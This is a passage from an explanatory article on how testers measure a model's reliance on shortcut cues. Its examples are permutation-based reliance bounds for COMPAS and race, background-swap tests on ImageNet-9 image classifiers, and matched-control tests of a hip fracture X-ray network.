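The bootstrap intervals account for sampling variation in the defendants. Fisher and colleagues repeatedly resampled the held-out cases, recalculated the range each time, and took a low percentile of the lower ends and a high percentile of the upper ends. If COMPAS had a ratio above 1.73 for race, sex and their unmeasured proxies, a range as low as the one they found would occur less than 5% of the time, provided that their assumptions hold. For the other group of variables, their text gives the corresponding threshold as 1.77,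 but the interval implies 1.62.

They conclude that race and sex play no role to a modest role, and matter less than age, prior offences and the felony charge. The two ranges support this because they don't overlap, although their bootstrap intervals do, between 1.62 and 1.73. The upper limit of 3.61 for the other three inputs comes from the cap on the weights rather than the accuracy requirement, so COMPAS could rely on them even more than the range suggests.

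A model can have a ratio close to 1 and still score groups noticeably differently. If the reference model simply added up its inputs' contributions and the whole ratio of 1.09 came from race, it would give Black defendants a higher score than otherwise identical white defendants by about 0.43 times its typical error. At 1.56, the gap would be slightly larger than the typical error. With only five inputs, the model makes fairly large errors, and a more accurate model with the same racial gap would have a higher ratio.

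The refitting ratio of 0.94 means that a model trained without race and sex did slightly better on the held-out defendants than the one trained with them. With only 500 training cases, the two extra inputs may have added more noise than information.

### Whether the range includes COMPAS

The range describes the substitute models. To apply it to COMPAS, Fisher and colleagues assume that at least one nearly equally good model in their class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on proxies missing from the data. This assumption is weaker than assuming COMPAS itself belongs to the class, but outsiders can't check it.

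Fisher and colleagues used a simulation to test what happens when such an assumption fails. They generated outcomes from a curved function of two inputs and estimated the function's reliance on each input using only linear models. With moderate curvature, their intervals still contained the true reliance at least 95% of the time, while ordinary bootstrap intervals did so less often. With stronger curvature, both methods fell below 95%, mostly because no well-performing linear model had the right reliance. More data generally made the problem worse, because the intervals narrowed around a wrong answer. Their intervals were more robust than the ordinary ones but typically two to four times as wide.

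The assumption is hard even to state exactly for COMPAS, because COMPAS predicts its own scores without error, so its loss before shuffling is zero and its loss ratio is undefined. The most natural reading is that the range covers the average COMPAS score among people with the same five recorded inputs. That average may not show a strong reliance on a question whose answers are missing from the records.

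To illustrate the difference, suppose that COMPAS simply added two inputs, prior offences and difficulty finding work, and that the public records contained only the first. The two racial groups are the same size. Both inputs have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3 with race, and they are related to each other only through race. The best substitute model would use race to stand in for the missing answers about work. It would add prior offences to 0.3 times race (coded to have variance 1), with a squared error of 0.91.

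| What the tester shuffles in the substitute model | Rise in squared error | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.18 | 1.20 |
| Prior offences | 2.00 | 3.20 |
| Race and prior offences, as one block | 2.54 | 3.79 |

Shuffling the answers about work inside the real program would change its scores by a mean square of 2, eleven times the 0.18 in the first row. Searching all linear models within 10% of the best one would raise the ratio for race only to about 1.4. The substitute captures only the part of the missing proxy that race predicts. That may be the part that matters if the concern is racial disparity, but the substitute would be a poor guide to how much COMPAS penalises unemployment.

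### Prior offences and the choice of group

The invented formula also shows what the test misses when a proxy is in the data but outside the shuffled group. Half of the racial gap in its scores comes from prior offences and half from difficulty finding work. Shuffling race leaves prior offences in place, so the ratio of 1.20 reflects only the half from difficulty finding work. Shuffling race and prior offences together includes both halves, but also removes everything else that prior offences contribute. Only 9% of the variance in prior offences is related to race, so most of the ratio of 3.79 is unrelated to race.

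The same choice arises in the real data. Fisher and colleagues point out that police don't arrest members of all groups in proportion to the crimes they commit, particularly for misdemeanours and drug offences. Prior convictions for misdemeanours may therefore be both a reasonable predictor of risk and a proxy for race. Their assumption about proxies covers only those missing from the records, and the number of prior offences is recorded. The figure of 1.56 is thus a limit only on how much race and sex add to predictions of the score based on age, prior offences and the type of charge, and doesn't cover everything in COMPAS that is related to race.

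A tester could move prior offences into the group with race and sex, but the test would then measure how much the model relies on all three together. People who think a long record is a fair reason to expect another crime would object to counting it as a shortcut cue, while people who think the record mainly reflects where police patrol would object to leaving it out. Better data on policing could narrow this disagreement, but part of it is about what courts may hold against a person, and a loss ratio can't settle that part. Fisher and colleagues write that they don't intend their labels "to be legally precise".

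Age is also related to race. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, report that the median age at a COMPAS assessment in Broward County was 27 for Black people and 33 for white people. They tested a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or younger and for nobody else. Its false alarm rate was about ten percentage points higher for Black defendants, even though the rule uses only age. If a tester treated every input related to race as inadmissible, both age and criminal record would be excluded, and Rudin and colleagues doubt that any useful predictors would remain.

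Grouping sex with race is also questionable. In ProPublica's data, 47.5% of women with a high-risk score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A model that ignored sex could therefore overstate the risk for women, so some people would accept sex as an input but reject race. The joint ratio of 1.09 can't show which of the two the reference model uses. It would help if testers also shuffled race alone and reported both results.

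### ProPublica's regression and the reply

ProPublica tried to separate race from other factors with a regression that held constant sex, age, number of prior offences, severity of the charge and whether the person reoffended. Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high general score, and 77% more likely to get a medium or high violence score. For a man between 25 and 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not reoffend, the coefficients for violence imply about a 10% chance of a medium or high score if he is white and 17% if he is Black.

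This result is similar in size to a loss ratio of 1.09. A logistic regression is equivalent to a model of a continuous score with a known amount of random noise, so its coefficients can be converted into a loss ratio. ProPublica's coefficients for race and sex in the violence regression convert to a ratio of about 1.1. The conversion is rough, since the two analyses control for slightly different things, but it suggests that 77% looks much worse than 1.09 mostly because the two figures use different scales.

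The disagreement is therefore more about the source of the racial gap than its size. Rudin and colleagues argue that ProPublica's regression modeled age badly. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives a formula in which age has a single weight, so the lowest scores at each age should lie on a straight line. Rudin and colleagues plotted the raw violence scores (before conversion to the scale from 1 to 10) and found a curve. Each additional year lowered the score by about 0.21 up to age 22, by 0.07 from 22 to 35, and by less after that. Since Black defendants in the county tend to be younger, a regression that models age badly can attribute an effect of age to race.

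Rudin and colleagues describe ProPublica's regression as assuming a linear effect of age, but ProPublica's published tables sort defendants into three age bands. The objection still applies in a different form, because the middle band puts a man of 26 and a man of 44 in the same group, while their raw scores differ by about 1.0 on the curve that Rudin and colleagues fitted.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from the scores and trained four kinds of model to predict the remainder, with and without race. For the violence score, adding race reduced the typical error of the linear model from 0.472 to 0.463, and that of boosted decision trees from 0.450 to 0.439. They regard this as no improvement, and hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are accounted for. But adding race reduced the error in all eight comparisons, four for each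 score, so race seems to add a little information.

This comparison relies on refitting, so it tests new models rather than COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues rightly note that an accurate model that uses race doesn't prove that COMPAS uses race or its proxies; by the same reasoning, finding an accurate model without race doesn't prove that COMPAS avoids them. The range from 1.00 to 1.56 shows this uncertainty better than either model alone.

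Rudin and colleagues also object to earlier attempts to explain COMPAS from ProPublica's limited set of inputs, because a model can use a recorded input to make up for a missing one. The objection applies equally to the analysis by Fisher and colleagues, which Rudin co-wrote. The public data contain answers to none of the 12 questions behind the work and education input. Rudin and colleagues raise the possibility that COMPAS depends more on such answers than on criminal history, and they cite a question about how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage as a direct proxy for socioeconomic status.

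The rejoinder *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* criticizes ProPublica's statistics and concludes that its article failed to show racial bias in COMPAS. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in the files on reoffending within two years. This error matters less for Fisher and colleagues, who predicted the COMPAS score and did not use later arrests as an input, although it could affect which defendants were in their sample.

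### Scores still in use

Hundreds of jurisdictions still use COMPAS, according to a January 2026 draft by Severson. Staff at a county jail in New Mexico use it to assign security levels, and Severson tested how well those levels predicted misconduct over 40,170 bookings. California's prison department has used COMPAS for at least a decade to score the risk of reoffending, according to LAist's *California admits using high-risk AI*.

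*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines near-equally good models for RisCanvi, a risk score that prisons in Catalonia have used for more than 15 years. RisCanvi is a logistic regression with 43 inputs, 23 of which can change during a sentence, and it sorts people into low, medium and high risk. TU Wien's *Im Zweifel für das geringere Risiko* ("when in doubt, the lower risk") explains that models of similar accuracy can rate the same prisoner's risk differently. The university's researchers propose resolving such conflicts in the prisoner's favour. Model class reliance would not reveal these conflicts, because it is calculated from average loss, and two models can rely equally on every group of inputs and still disagree about particular people.

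Anyone with access to the COMPAS program could replace much of this inference with a direct test. In a passage quoted by Rudin and colleagues, Northpointe says that every agency using its tools has full access to the variables, logic and scoring. Defendants don't have that access, and since a 2016 Wisconsin case, reports to sentencing courts in the state must include a warning that the company has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors.

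An agency with that access could take completed questionnaires, shuffle the answers about work and education across people as one block, and recalculate the scores. It could then repeat the test with prior offences added to the block, so that readers who disagree about which inputs are admissible could each find the relevant figure. Shuffling race would not change the scores, because the program never receives it.

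The agency would also have to choose a label. If it used later arrests, any bias in policing would affect the loss as well as the inputs, and a proxy for heavily policed neighbourhoods could look like genuine evidence. Fisher and colleagues mention an alternative from earlier research, measuring how much the predictions change after the shuffle. This requires no label and would show how many people move from one risk category to another.

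## Image backgrounds swapped between photographs

Many image classifiers are public, so testers can run them on any picture and don't need substitute models like those in the COMPAS analysis. The hard part is making the shuffled inputs. The suspected shortcut cue is the background. Fish usually appear in front of water and birds in front of branches or sky, so a classifier can learn to identify the animal partly from the background.

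Background pixels form a natural cue group because they depict a scene, such as a lake, only in combination. A typical classifier receives images of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 50,000 pixels each. Shuffling one background pixel across the test images changes almost nothing, because the surrounding pixels still show the same scene. Shuffling each background pixel with its own permutation turns the background into coloured static. Moving the whole background between images as one block keeps the scene intact.

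Backgrounds don't line up from photograph to photograph the way table columns line up from row to row, because objects differ in outline. The tester has to cut the object out of one photograph, remove the object from another, fill the hole it leaves, and paste the first object in. This editing can itself cause errors, which the tester has to separate from the effect of the new background.

### Same-class and random backgrounds

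Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues built a widely used version of this test in *Noise or Signal* (2020). They grouped some of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Their data set, ImageNet-9, has 450 test images per class. They used a segmentation program to cut out the objects. To make an empty background, they deleted the rectangle around a photograph's object and filled it with copies of a strip from the rest of the picture.

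They then pasted the objects onto these backgrounds. In the version called Mixed-Rand, each background comes from a photograph of a randomly chosen class. In Mixed-Same, it comes from a photograph of the object's own class. The *background gap* is a model's accuracy on Mixed-Same minus its accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

Mixed-Rand amounts to an unconditional permutation, since the background no longer carries information about the label. Mixed-Same shuffles backgrounds only within each class, so a background still indicates the right class but no longer comes from the same photograph as the object. Both versions contain the same kinds of cuts and seams.

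ResNet-50, a common image classifier trained on ImageNet, correctly classified 96.2% of the original images. Its accuracy was 82.3% on Mixed-Same, where the background still indicates the right class, and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. Changing the background's class accounts for only 6.0 points of the 19.9-point drop from the original images to Mixed-Rand. The other 13.9 points are already lost on Mixed-Same, so a tester who skipped Mixed-Same might attribute the whole drop to the background.

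The table compares this model with four others of the same design that Xiao and colleagues trained on different images. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Training images | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Total drop | Background gap | Rest of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 19.9 | 6.0 | 13.9 |
| Nine classes, large set | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 20.7 | 14.3 | 6.4 |
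| Nine classes, small set | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 32.4 | 20.2 | 12.2 |
| Mixed-Same | 75.0 | 74.4 | 51.4 | 23.7 | 23.0 | 0.6 |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 1.7 | −0.2 | 1.9 |

The model trained on ImageNet has a background gap of 6.0 points, and the one trained on the large nine-class set has a gap of 14.3 points. Without Mixed-Same, the two models would look about equally dependent on backgrounds, because their total drops are 19.9 and 20.7 points.

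The same contrast appears across model designs. Five models pre-trained on ImageNet had gaps of 6 to 14 points, while five trained only on the large nine-class set had gaps of 13 to 22. Xiao and colleagues tested two explanations for this difference but left the question open. Training on finer classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more images of the same classes hardly reduced it.

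### What the same-class swap leaves uncontrolled

Mixed-Same controls for editing artefacts. Xiao and colleagues mention rough edges and traces of the old background, and show that such artefacts can carry information. A model they trained on objects against plain black reached about 23% accuracy on pictures with no object, where guessing gives 11%. It had apparently learned to use the size of the removed rectangle, which reveals the size of the object.

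The control doesn't show how much of the 13.9 points comes from artefacts, because the swap also mismatches objects and scenes. Boats and lorries are both vehicles, so Mixed-Same can put a boat on a motorway. Lighting, perspective and scale stop matching too. If a model uses the sea to recognise boats, some of that reliance counts towards the 13.9 points but isn't included in the gap of 6.0, which measures reliance only on what the background reveals about the nine broad classes.

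Artefacts may also differ between the two versions. A fish cut out with a thin rim of water blends into another underwater scene but stands out against grass. Some of the 6.0-point gap could therefore come from more visible seams rather than from the background's class.

The problem also affects their finding that models need the background to classify about 35% of images correctly. They counted an image if the model recognised the original but failed on the Mixed-Rand version. The drop on Mixed-Same suggests that some of those failures could come from cutting objects out badly.

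A further control would separate errors caused by pasting from errors caused by a mismatch between object and background. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, cut objects out of photographs and pasted them back onto their original backgrounds. The pairing is unchanged, so any loss of accuracy comes from the editing. Li used 40 ImageNet classifiers, half to choose backgrounds and half for testing. A test classifier passed if pasting back changed its number of correct answers by no more than 8 in 800. On one set of photographs, 18 of the 20 test classifiers passed, and on another, 14 did.

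With good outlines, pasting alone often changes accuracy by a point or less, although gains and losses that cancel would not show up in this check. If that were also true of ImageNet-9, most of the 13.9 points would reflect the lost fit between object and background. But Li's photographs come from COCO, which includes object outlines, while the outlines in ImageNet-9 come from an automatic program and are probably rougher. Adding pasted-back images to ImageNet-9 would measure the effect of pasting there.

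### Training on random backgrounds

The model trained on Mixed-Rand has almost no background gap. Its accuracy on Mixed-Rand is 71.5%, compared with 53.6% for a model trained on the same number of original images. On backgrounds alone, the Mixed-Rand model is about 15% accurate, while the model trained on original images is 41% accurate.

This independence comes with a drop in accuracy on original images from 86.0% to 73.2%, but most of the drop seems to come from training on cut-and-pasted pictures. The model trained on Mixed-Same, whose backgrounds do indicate the class, reaches only 75.0% on original images. That suggests the cut-and-pasted pictures account for about 11 points of the drop, and the uninformative backgrounds for fewer than 2. Cleaner composites, or a mixture of composites and originals, might remove the reliance on backgrounds with a much smaller loss of accuracy, but Xiao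 and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

### Backgrounds chosen to mislead

Xiao and colleagues also looked for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the model predict the background's class instead of the object's.

This result comes from a search for the worst case, so it can't be compared with a drop in average accuracy. The nine classes supply up to 3,600 test backgrounds that don't match a given object. If each independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of fooling the model, searching all 3,600 would succeed for 97% of objects. The worst-case result matters if somebody can choose the background to cause an error.

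Some backgrounds were far more misleading than chance would suggest. When objects from other classes were placed on the background of one insect picture, a model classified 52% of them as insects. Averaging over random backgrounds would hide the effect of such a strong cue.

Li tested the choice of backgrounds more systematically, with eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background. Li used half of the classifiers to find the hardest pairing, meaning the one with the lowest accuracy when each kind of object gets a different kind of background. On new photographs, the 14 test classifiers that passed the pasting check were right 50.3% of the time with random pairings and 43.7% with the hardest one. Li had chosen the pairing using different classifiers and photographs, so the drop isn't a result of searching the test data.

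Two combinations caused most of the drop in accuracy. Accuracy was 23 points lower for aeroplanes in front of buildings than for aeroplanes on random backgrounds, and 14 points lower for trucks on the sea than for trucks elsewhere. When Li removed those two objects and two backgrounds, the hardest remaining pairing lowered accuracy by only 3.0 points. An average drop can depend heavily on a few combinations, so testers should report which ones.

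### Background gaps in recent models

Background gaps still occur. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) gives results for three image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. Each has a simple classifier on top, trained on the original ImageNet-9 images. The gaps in the last column are calculated from the two drops, and all these figures are in percentage points.

| Encoder | Drop from original to Mixed-Same | Drop from original to Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
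|---|---|---|---|
| LeVLJEPA | 5.95 | 17.21 | 11.3 |
| InfoNCE | 6.57 | 18.67 | 12.1 |
| SigLIP | 7.03 | 18.09 | 11.1 |

LeVLJEPA has the smallest total drop, but SigLIP has the smallest background gap. Their gaps differ by 0.2 points, or about eight of the 4,050 test images, which is too small a difference to show reliably which encoder depends less on backgrounds. These gaps are close to those of the better models trained on nine classes in 2020. The classifiers on top of the encoders also learned from original images, in which the background was a useful cue.

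Removing the background can help one model recognise objects and hinder another. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) tested two models that answer questions about pictures. LLaVA named 71% of objects correctly when they stood alone and 62% when the rest of the scene was visible. InternVL did better with the scene.

An average also hides differences between images. *DECAF* (You, 2026) audited 72 models on ImageNet-9, 24 of them off the shelf, by comparing each model's responses to the same object on different backgrounds. The method gradually reveals both pictures, starting from a blur, and records how far the model's scores differ as they sharpen. Two differences of the same size can mean different things. The background may push the score in the same direction throughout, its effect may reverse, or the difference may disappear once both pictures are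 fully revealed.

The simple difference in score between the finished pictures was best at finding images on which a new background disrupted the model's output. Its AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.93 for the gradual method's measure of consistent effects. This was expected, because the audit defined disruption by the model's output on the finished pictures. The gradual method was more useful when the two finished pictures received nearly equal scores. Among those images, it identified the ones on which other background changes would still disrupt the output, with an AUROC of 0.88. A near-zero difference for one swap therefore doesn't show that the model is insensitive to that image's background.

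### Backgrounds at increasing distance from the object

Mixed-Rand does not distinguish between wrong backgrounds by how unlikely they are, so a wolf in a dog's garden counts the same as a wolf in a bathroom. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) measured how recognition changes as object and background become less related in *How Far Is Too Far?*. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes, and inserted other objects from 918 classes.

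The distance between an object and a background comes from ten trained classifiers. Each classifier stores a list of weights for every class, and classes that look alike tend to have similar lists. The distance is the average dissimilarity between the weights for the inserted object's class and those for the class of the object it replaced.

Across 35 models, accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points from the most similar to the most dissimilar backgrounds. All these pictures are composites, so any loss of accuracy from pasting largely cancels out in the comparison, as it does with Mixed-Same. Bersch and colleagues explicitly exclude the difference in accuracy between the original photographs and the composites from this decline, because scaling and inserting an object may themselves lower accuracy.

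The average decline came mostly from natural scenes. In some scenes with human-made surroundings, objects became easier to recognise as the distance grew. The decline held for distances based on several independently trained vision models, but distances based on language or on a dictionary's hierarchy of concepts gave different curves. The decline therefore depends on how different the classes look to classifiers, which may not match how strange a person finds the scene.

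### Replacing the background inside the network

A tester can replace the background at a later stage of the model's calculation instead of changing the picture. An image classifier processes a picture in layers, and at most layers it keeps a set of numbers, or *state*, for each position in the image. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, used a five-step procedure with matched pairs of pictures, which show the same object with and without the original background.

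1. Run the classifier on both pictures and store the states at every layer.
2. At one layer, replace the states at the background positions of the original picture with those from its partner.
3. Continue the calculation from that layer and record the score of the class that the model originally chose.
4. Divide the fall in this score by the fall that results from changing the background in the picture itself.
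5. Repeat the replacement separately at each of the other layers.

With z for the score of the originally chosen class, the result for layer l is

$$W_l = \frac{z(\text{original}) - z(\text{states replaced at layer } l)}{z(\text{original}) - z(\text{background changed in the picture})}$$

A value of 1 means the replacement removes all of the background's effect, and 0 means it removes none of it. Wang and Lu tested two classifier designs on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, composite data sets in which the background usually matches the type of bird or car. In 86% to 93% of the pairs, the value fell to a low level and stayed there. This typically happened between 57% and 66% of the way through the network.

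The model was still using the background at that depth, but replacing the states at the background positions could no longer remove its effect. Each layer combines information from different positions, so the states at the object's positions come to contain information about the background. One copy of the cue therefore stays in place, as with the two near-identical groups in the earlier simulation. Changing the picture before the first layer avoids this, because information about the object and the background has not yet mixed.

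Information also spreads from the object to the background. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) reports that in vision transformers, where every position can exchange information with every other, background positions indicated the object's class about 90% of the time. This effect faded when the object was covered. Replacing late background states with those from an unrelated picture would therefore remove real evidence about the object along with the cue. Matched pairs largely prevent this because both pictures contain the same object.

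Wang and Lu checked that the pattern wasn't a general effect of replacing states. It did not appear when they replaced random areas of the same size, or when they used states from a picture that had been edited in a similar way but kept the cue. When they replaced a larger area, the loss of control still occurred, but at a later layer. They kept only pairs in which the background clearly affected the score, so their percentages describe where the background's influence goes, not how often models rely on it.

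They also used the result to correct models. On Waterbirds, the standard classifiers were 75.8% accurate on the worst combination of bird and background. Removing the background raised this to 85.7% but lowered accuracy from 98.1% to 93.0% where bird and background agreed. Resetting the background states at a layer chosen for each picture raised accuracy on the worst combination to 93.8% and kept it at 97.2% where bird and background agreed. This correction requires someone to mark the background first.

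Matched pairs are useful in the simpler test too. A gap of 6.0 points on ImageNet-9 means 243 fewer correct answers on Mixed-Rand than on Mixed-Same. By comparing the two versions of each object, the tester can also count how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, which would reveal whether some changes cancelled out.

### Removing pieces without replacing them

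Vision transformers allow a test that needs no new background. They divide a picture into small squares, called tokens, and can still run if some are missing. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) remove one of 196 tokens at a time and record how much the model's confidence in the right class falls. They then divide the average fall for tokens outside the rectangle around the object by the average for those inside. A ratio above 1 means the surroundings matter more per token than the object. A second version compares the largest falls instead of the averages.

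The method avoids seams, filled holes and mismatched lighting. Using it, Kang and colleagues found that models of the same design can rely on the background to very different degrees, depending on how they were trained. Comparing the largest drops works well for a small cue such as a watermark, which may occupy only a few tokens.

Removing background tokens one at a time has the same weakness as shuffling columns one at a time, because the remaining tokens may still show the same lake. Removing all the tokens outside the rectangle together would treat the background as a block. But the model would then receive far fewer tokens than usual, and its errors could again come partly from the unfamiliar input.

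### Whether an unusual scene is a fair test

A truck on the open sea is rare, but it has a correct label, unlike the impossible combinations described at the start. The picture itself can still be impossible, because Li scales every object to about the same size and places it in the centre, so the truck floats above the water without a shadow. A low score on such pictures could mean that the model relies on roads to recognise trucks, or that it handles floating trucks badly.

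How much the failure matters depends on the use. A system that warns drivers has to recognise a cow on a motorway, and the warning is needed because the cow is somewhere unusual. Someone sorting holiday photographs may want a model that uses the sea to identify a distant boat. Xiao and colleagues accept that context can be useful, since people rely on it too, especially when an object is blurred. They object mainly to models relying on the background when the object is clearly visible. Testers could separate these cases by reporting one gap for large, sharp objects and another for small or blurred ones.

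The loss a user sees also depends on how often unusual backgrounds occur. A randomly chosen background comes from the object's own class one time in nine, so the gap of 6.0 points corresponds to a loss of about 6.8 points on pictures whose background comes from a different class. The average loss would be about 0.14 points if 2% of a user's pictures had such backgrounds, and nearly 6.8 points for someone who photographs animals only in unexpected places.

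Rarity doesn't fully predict which scenes cause errors. Aeroplanes in front of buildings gave the largest drop in Li's experiment, yet 37% of the aeroplane photographs in COCO also contain a building. Li's backgrounds are almost entirely one material, so the aeroplane appears against a solid façade instead of beside a terminal. The façade's lines and windows may make the aeroplane's outline harder to find, and the errors would then be weak evidence of a learned link between aeroplanes and sky. Real photographs of aeroplanes close to buildings would help to distinguish these explanations, because they contain neither seams nor impossible lighting.

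## Hip fractures predicted from the patient and the scanner

Many cues in medical images can't be cut out the way a background can be cut away from an animal, because they don't occupy separate pixels. A patient's age affects how every bone in a hip X-ray looks, and the scanner affects the contrast and grain of the whole image. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) tested, without altering any image, whether a network relied on such cues.

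### What the X-rays revealed besides the fracture

The dataset contained 23,602 hip X-rays of 9,024 patients, taken in the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York between 2008 and 2016. A program labeled about 3% of the X-rays as showing a fracture, based on the radiologists' notes. The training set had 17,587 images. The test set had 5,970 images from other patients, and 207 of those images showed a fracture. The hospital records supplied five patient traits (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 process variables, such as the scanner, the department and the priority of the order.

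Badgeley and colleagues shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels. The network, trained on everyday photographs, converted each image into 2,048 numbers, which they condensed to ten. A logistic regression then predicted fractures from those ten. This design was meant for comparing many models quickly rather than building the best possible detector.

Similar regressions predicted all 19 other variables better than chance. The AUROC was a perfect 1.00 for distinguishing the two most common scanners, 0.98 for the manufacturer and 0.79 for whether the order was urgent. Fifteen of the 19 variables were associated with fracture. The 1.00 measures only how well the scanner can be identified from the images. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for detecting shortcuts, mistakenly cites the study as showing that the scanner predicts fractures perfectly.

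| Inputs used to predict fracture | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.78 | 0.74–0.81 |
| Patient traits | 0.79 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Process variables | 0.89 | 0.87–0.91 |
| Patient traits and process variables | 0.87 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Image and patient traits | 0.86 | 0.83–0.89 |
| All three | 0.91 | 0.90–0.93 |

Process variables, which describe how the hospital handled a patient, predicted fractures better than the X-ray did. Adding the image to the process variables gave no improvement, but adding it to both process variables and patient traits raised the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.91. That gain may not come from signs of fracture in the image, because Badgeley and colleagues had to fill in many missing records and the image may have supplied information those records lacked.

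### Why there is no block to shuffle

Shuffling the recorded variables would not change the network's predictions, because the network receives only the X-ray. To shuffle the cue itself, a tester would have to edit each X-ray to show the effects of another patient's age or scanner. The bone that shows the patient's age is also the bone that may be broken, so editing the signs of age would also change the evidence of a fracture.

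Shuffling the ten numbers inside the model doesn't solve the problem either. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of them, and shuffling those eight would also remove most of the information about the fracture that the network had extracted.

Covering parts of the image works only if the cue and the evidence are in different places. *Mask of Truth* reports that masking gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays but no sign of them in eye photographs used to detect glaucoma, where a cue may lie in the same region as the disease. *RoentMod* instead uses a generative model to modify chest X-rays. Such a model could in principle change one property and leave the rest unchanged, but if it was trained on hospital images, it may also have learned the correlations the tester wants to break.

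### Selecting real cases instead

Badgeley and colleagues left the images alone and changed which ones they tested on.

1. Fix the trained network.
2. Keep all 207 test images with a fracture.
3. Choose the variables to match on, and fill in missing values.
4. Calculate how much each fracture case differs from each case without a fracture. Gower's distance, which they used, scores the difference on every variable from 0 to 1 and averages the scores.
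5. For each fracture case, select the closest case without a fracture that is still available.
6. Check that the matched variables are no longer associated with fracture.
7. Run the unchanged network on the selected images and compare its AUROC with that on an equally small set with randomly chosen controls (the cases without a fracture).

The last two columns below come from counts in Badgeley and colleagues' 2018 preprint of the study. The preprint's table gives 0.53 instead of 0.52 for the final set.

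| Test set | Images | AUROC (95% interval) | Fractures flagged | Controls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 5,970 | 0.78 (0.74–0.81) | 74% | 26% |
| Random controls | 416 | 0.77 (0.73–0.82) | 75% | 23% |
| Matched on age and sex | 405 | 0.76 (0.71–0.81) | 78% | 34% |
| Matched on all patient traits | 416 | 0.67 (0.62–0.72) | 75% | 45% |
| Matched on patient traits and process variables | 411 | 0.52 (0.46–0.58) | 74% | 63% |

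When the controls were matched to the fracture patients on every recorded variable, the network did no better than guessing. The fracture images are the same in every row, so the drop in performance comes entirely from the controls. As the controls became more similar to the fracture patients in age, symptoms and route through the hospital, the network wrongly flagged more of them as having fractures.

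Badgeley and colleagues conclude that the network predicted fractures indirectly, through the matched variables. The last step matched all the process variables at once, and matching on patient traits had already evened out the fracture rates of the two most common scanners, so the result doesn't isolate the scanner's effect. Later papers often cite it as if it did. The interval for the last row is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the 411 images as independent even though they come from only 186 patients.

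Another hip fracture detector, which Gale and colleagues had trained on emergency patients in Adelaide, passed the same test, with an AUROC of 0.99 for both random and matched controls. It had twice as many training images, a fracture rate of 12%, and a first stage that zoomed in on the hip joint at much higher resolution. However, the Adelaide records contained fewer variables to match on, and those were less strongly associated with fracture, so the test was easier to pass.

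The contrast suggests why the New York network used shortcuts. It trained on only 572 fracture images, and shrinking each image and condensing it to ten numbers may erase a thin fracture line. Age and scanner affect the whole image, so their effects would remain.

### What matching costs

Every image in a matched set shows a real patient, so the network never has to extrapolate to an impossible one. A shuffle keeps every case, but the fully matched set left out 93% of the test images and included 6 scanners instead of 11.

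Matching also controls only for recorded variables. If a network still does well on the matched set, it may be detecting the disease or using a cue that is missing from the records. Matches can also be poor, because even the closest available control may not be very similar to the patient.

The most awkward drawback of matching is that it changes the mix of patients. The average age was 61 in the full test set and 74 in the fully matched one, and the share of patients with a recent fall rose from 19% to 40%. Fractures may be harder to recognise in the matched group, for example because worn or thin bones make the images harder to read.

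Matching controls to cases on risk factors causes a related problem in research on biomarkers, which are measurements that indicate disease. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2012), in *Biases introduced by choosing controls to match risk factors of cases*, used simulations and data on critically ill patients to show that matching can make a marker look much less accurate than it is, especially if the marker correlates strongly with the matched variables. Matching can also reverse the ranking of two markers. *The Search for Clinically Useful Biomarkers of Complex Disease* explains that matching makes the controls more like the cases in everything that correlates with the matched factor, which obscures true differences.

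Suppose a model measures one genuine sign of a disease and ignores age. The sign and age are both normally distributed, with means one standard deviation higher in sick patients, and their correlation is 0.5 among patients with the same diagnosis. On ordinary cases, the model's AUROC is 0.76. Healthy patients selected to match the sick ones in age are older than usual, so the sign averages half a standard deviation higher in them than in other healthy patients. The AUROC falls to 0.64, even though the model doesn't use age. If a tester could shuffle age, the measured reliance on it would correctly be zero.

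If the sign were unrelated to age among patients with the same diagnosis, matching would leave the AUROC at 0.76. A visible break nearly meets this condition, because an unbroken hip doesn't show one at any age. A network that detected breaks would therefore be unlikely to drop to 0.52. The smaller fall to 0.67 is more ambiguous.

### Telling harder cases from a shortcut

One check is to have radiologists read the random and matched sets without seeing the records. If their accuracy falls as much as the network's, the matched cases are harder. If their accuracy stays the same, the network was probably using the matched variables.

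Another check, which Sharma (2026) uses in *Shortcut or Overlap*, measures how closely a model's disease score follows age among patients without the disease. The equivalent in the hip study would be to compare fracture scores between scanners among patients without a fracture. A large difference couldn't come from detecting fractures, but it could come from something that resembles one, such as an old injury.

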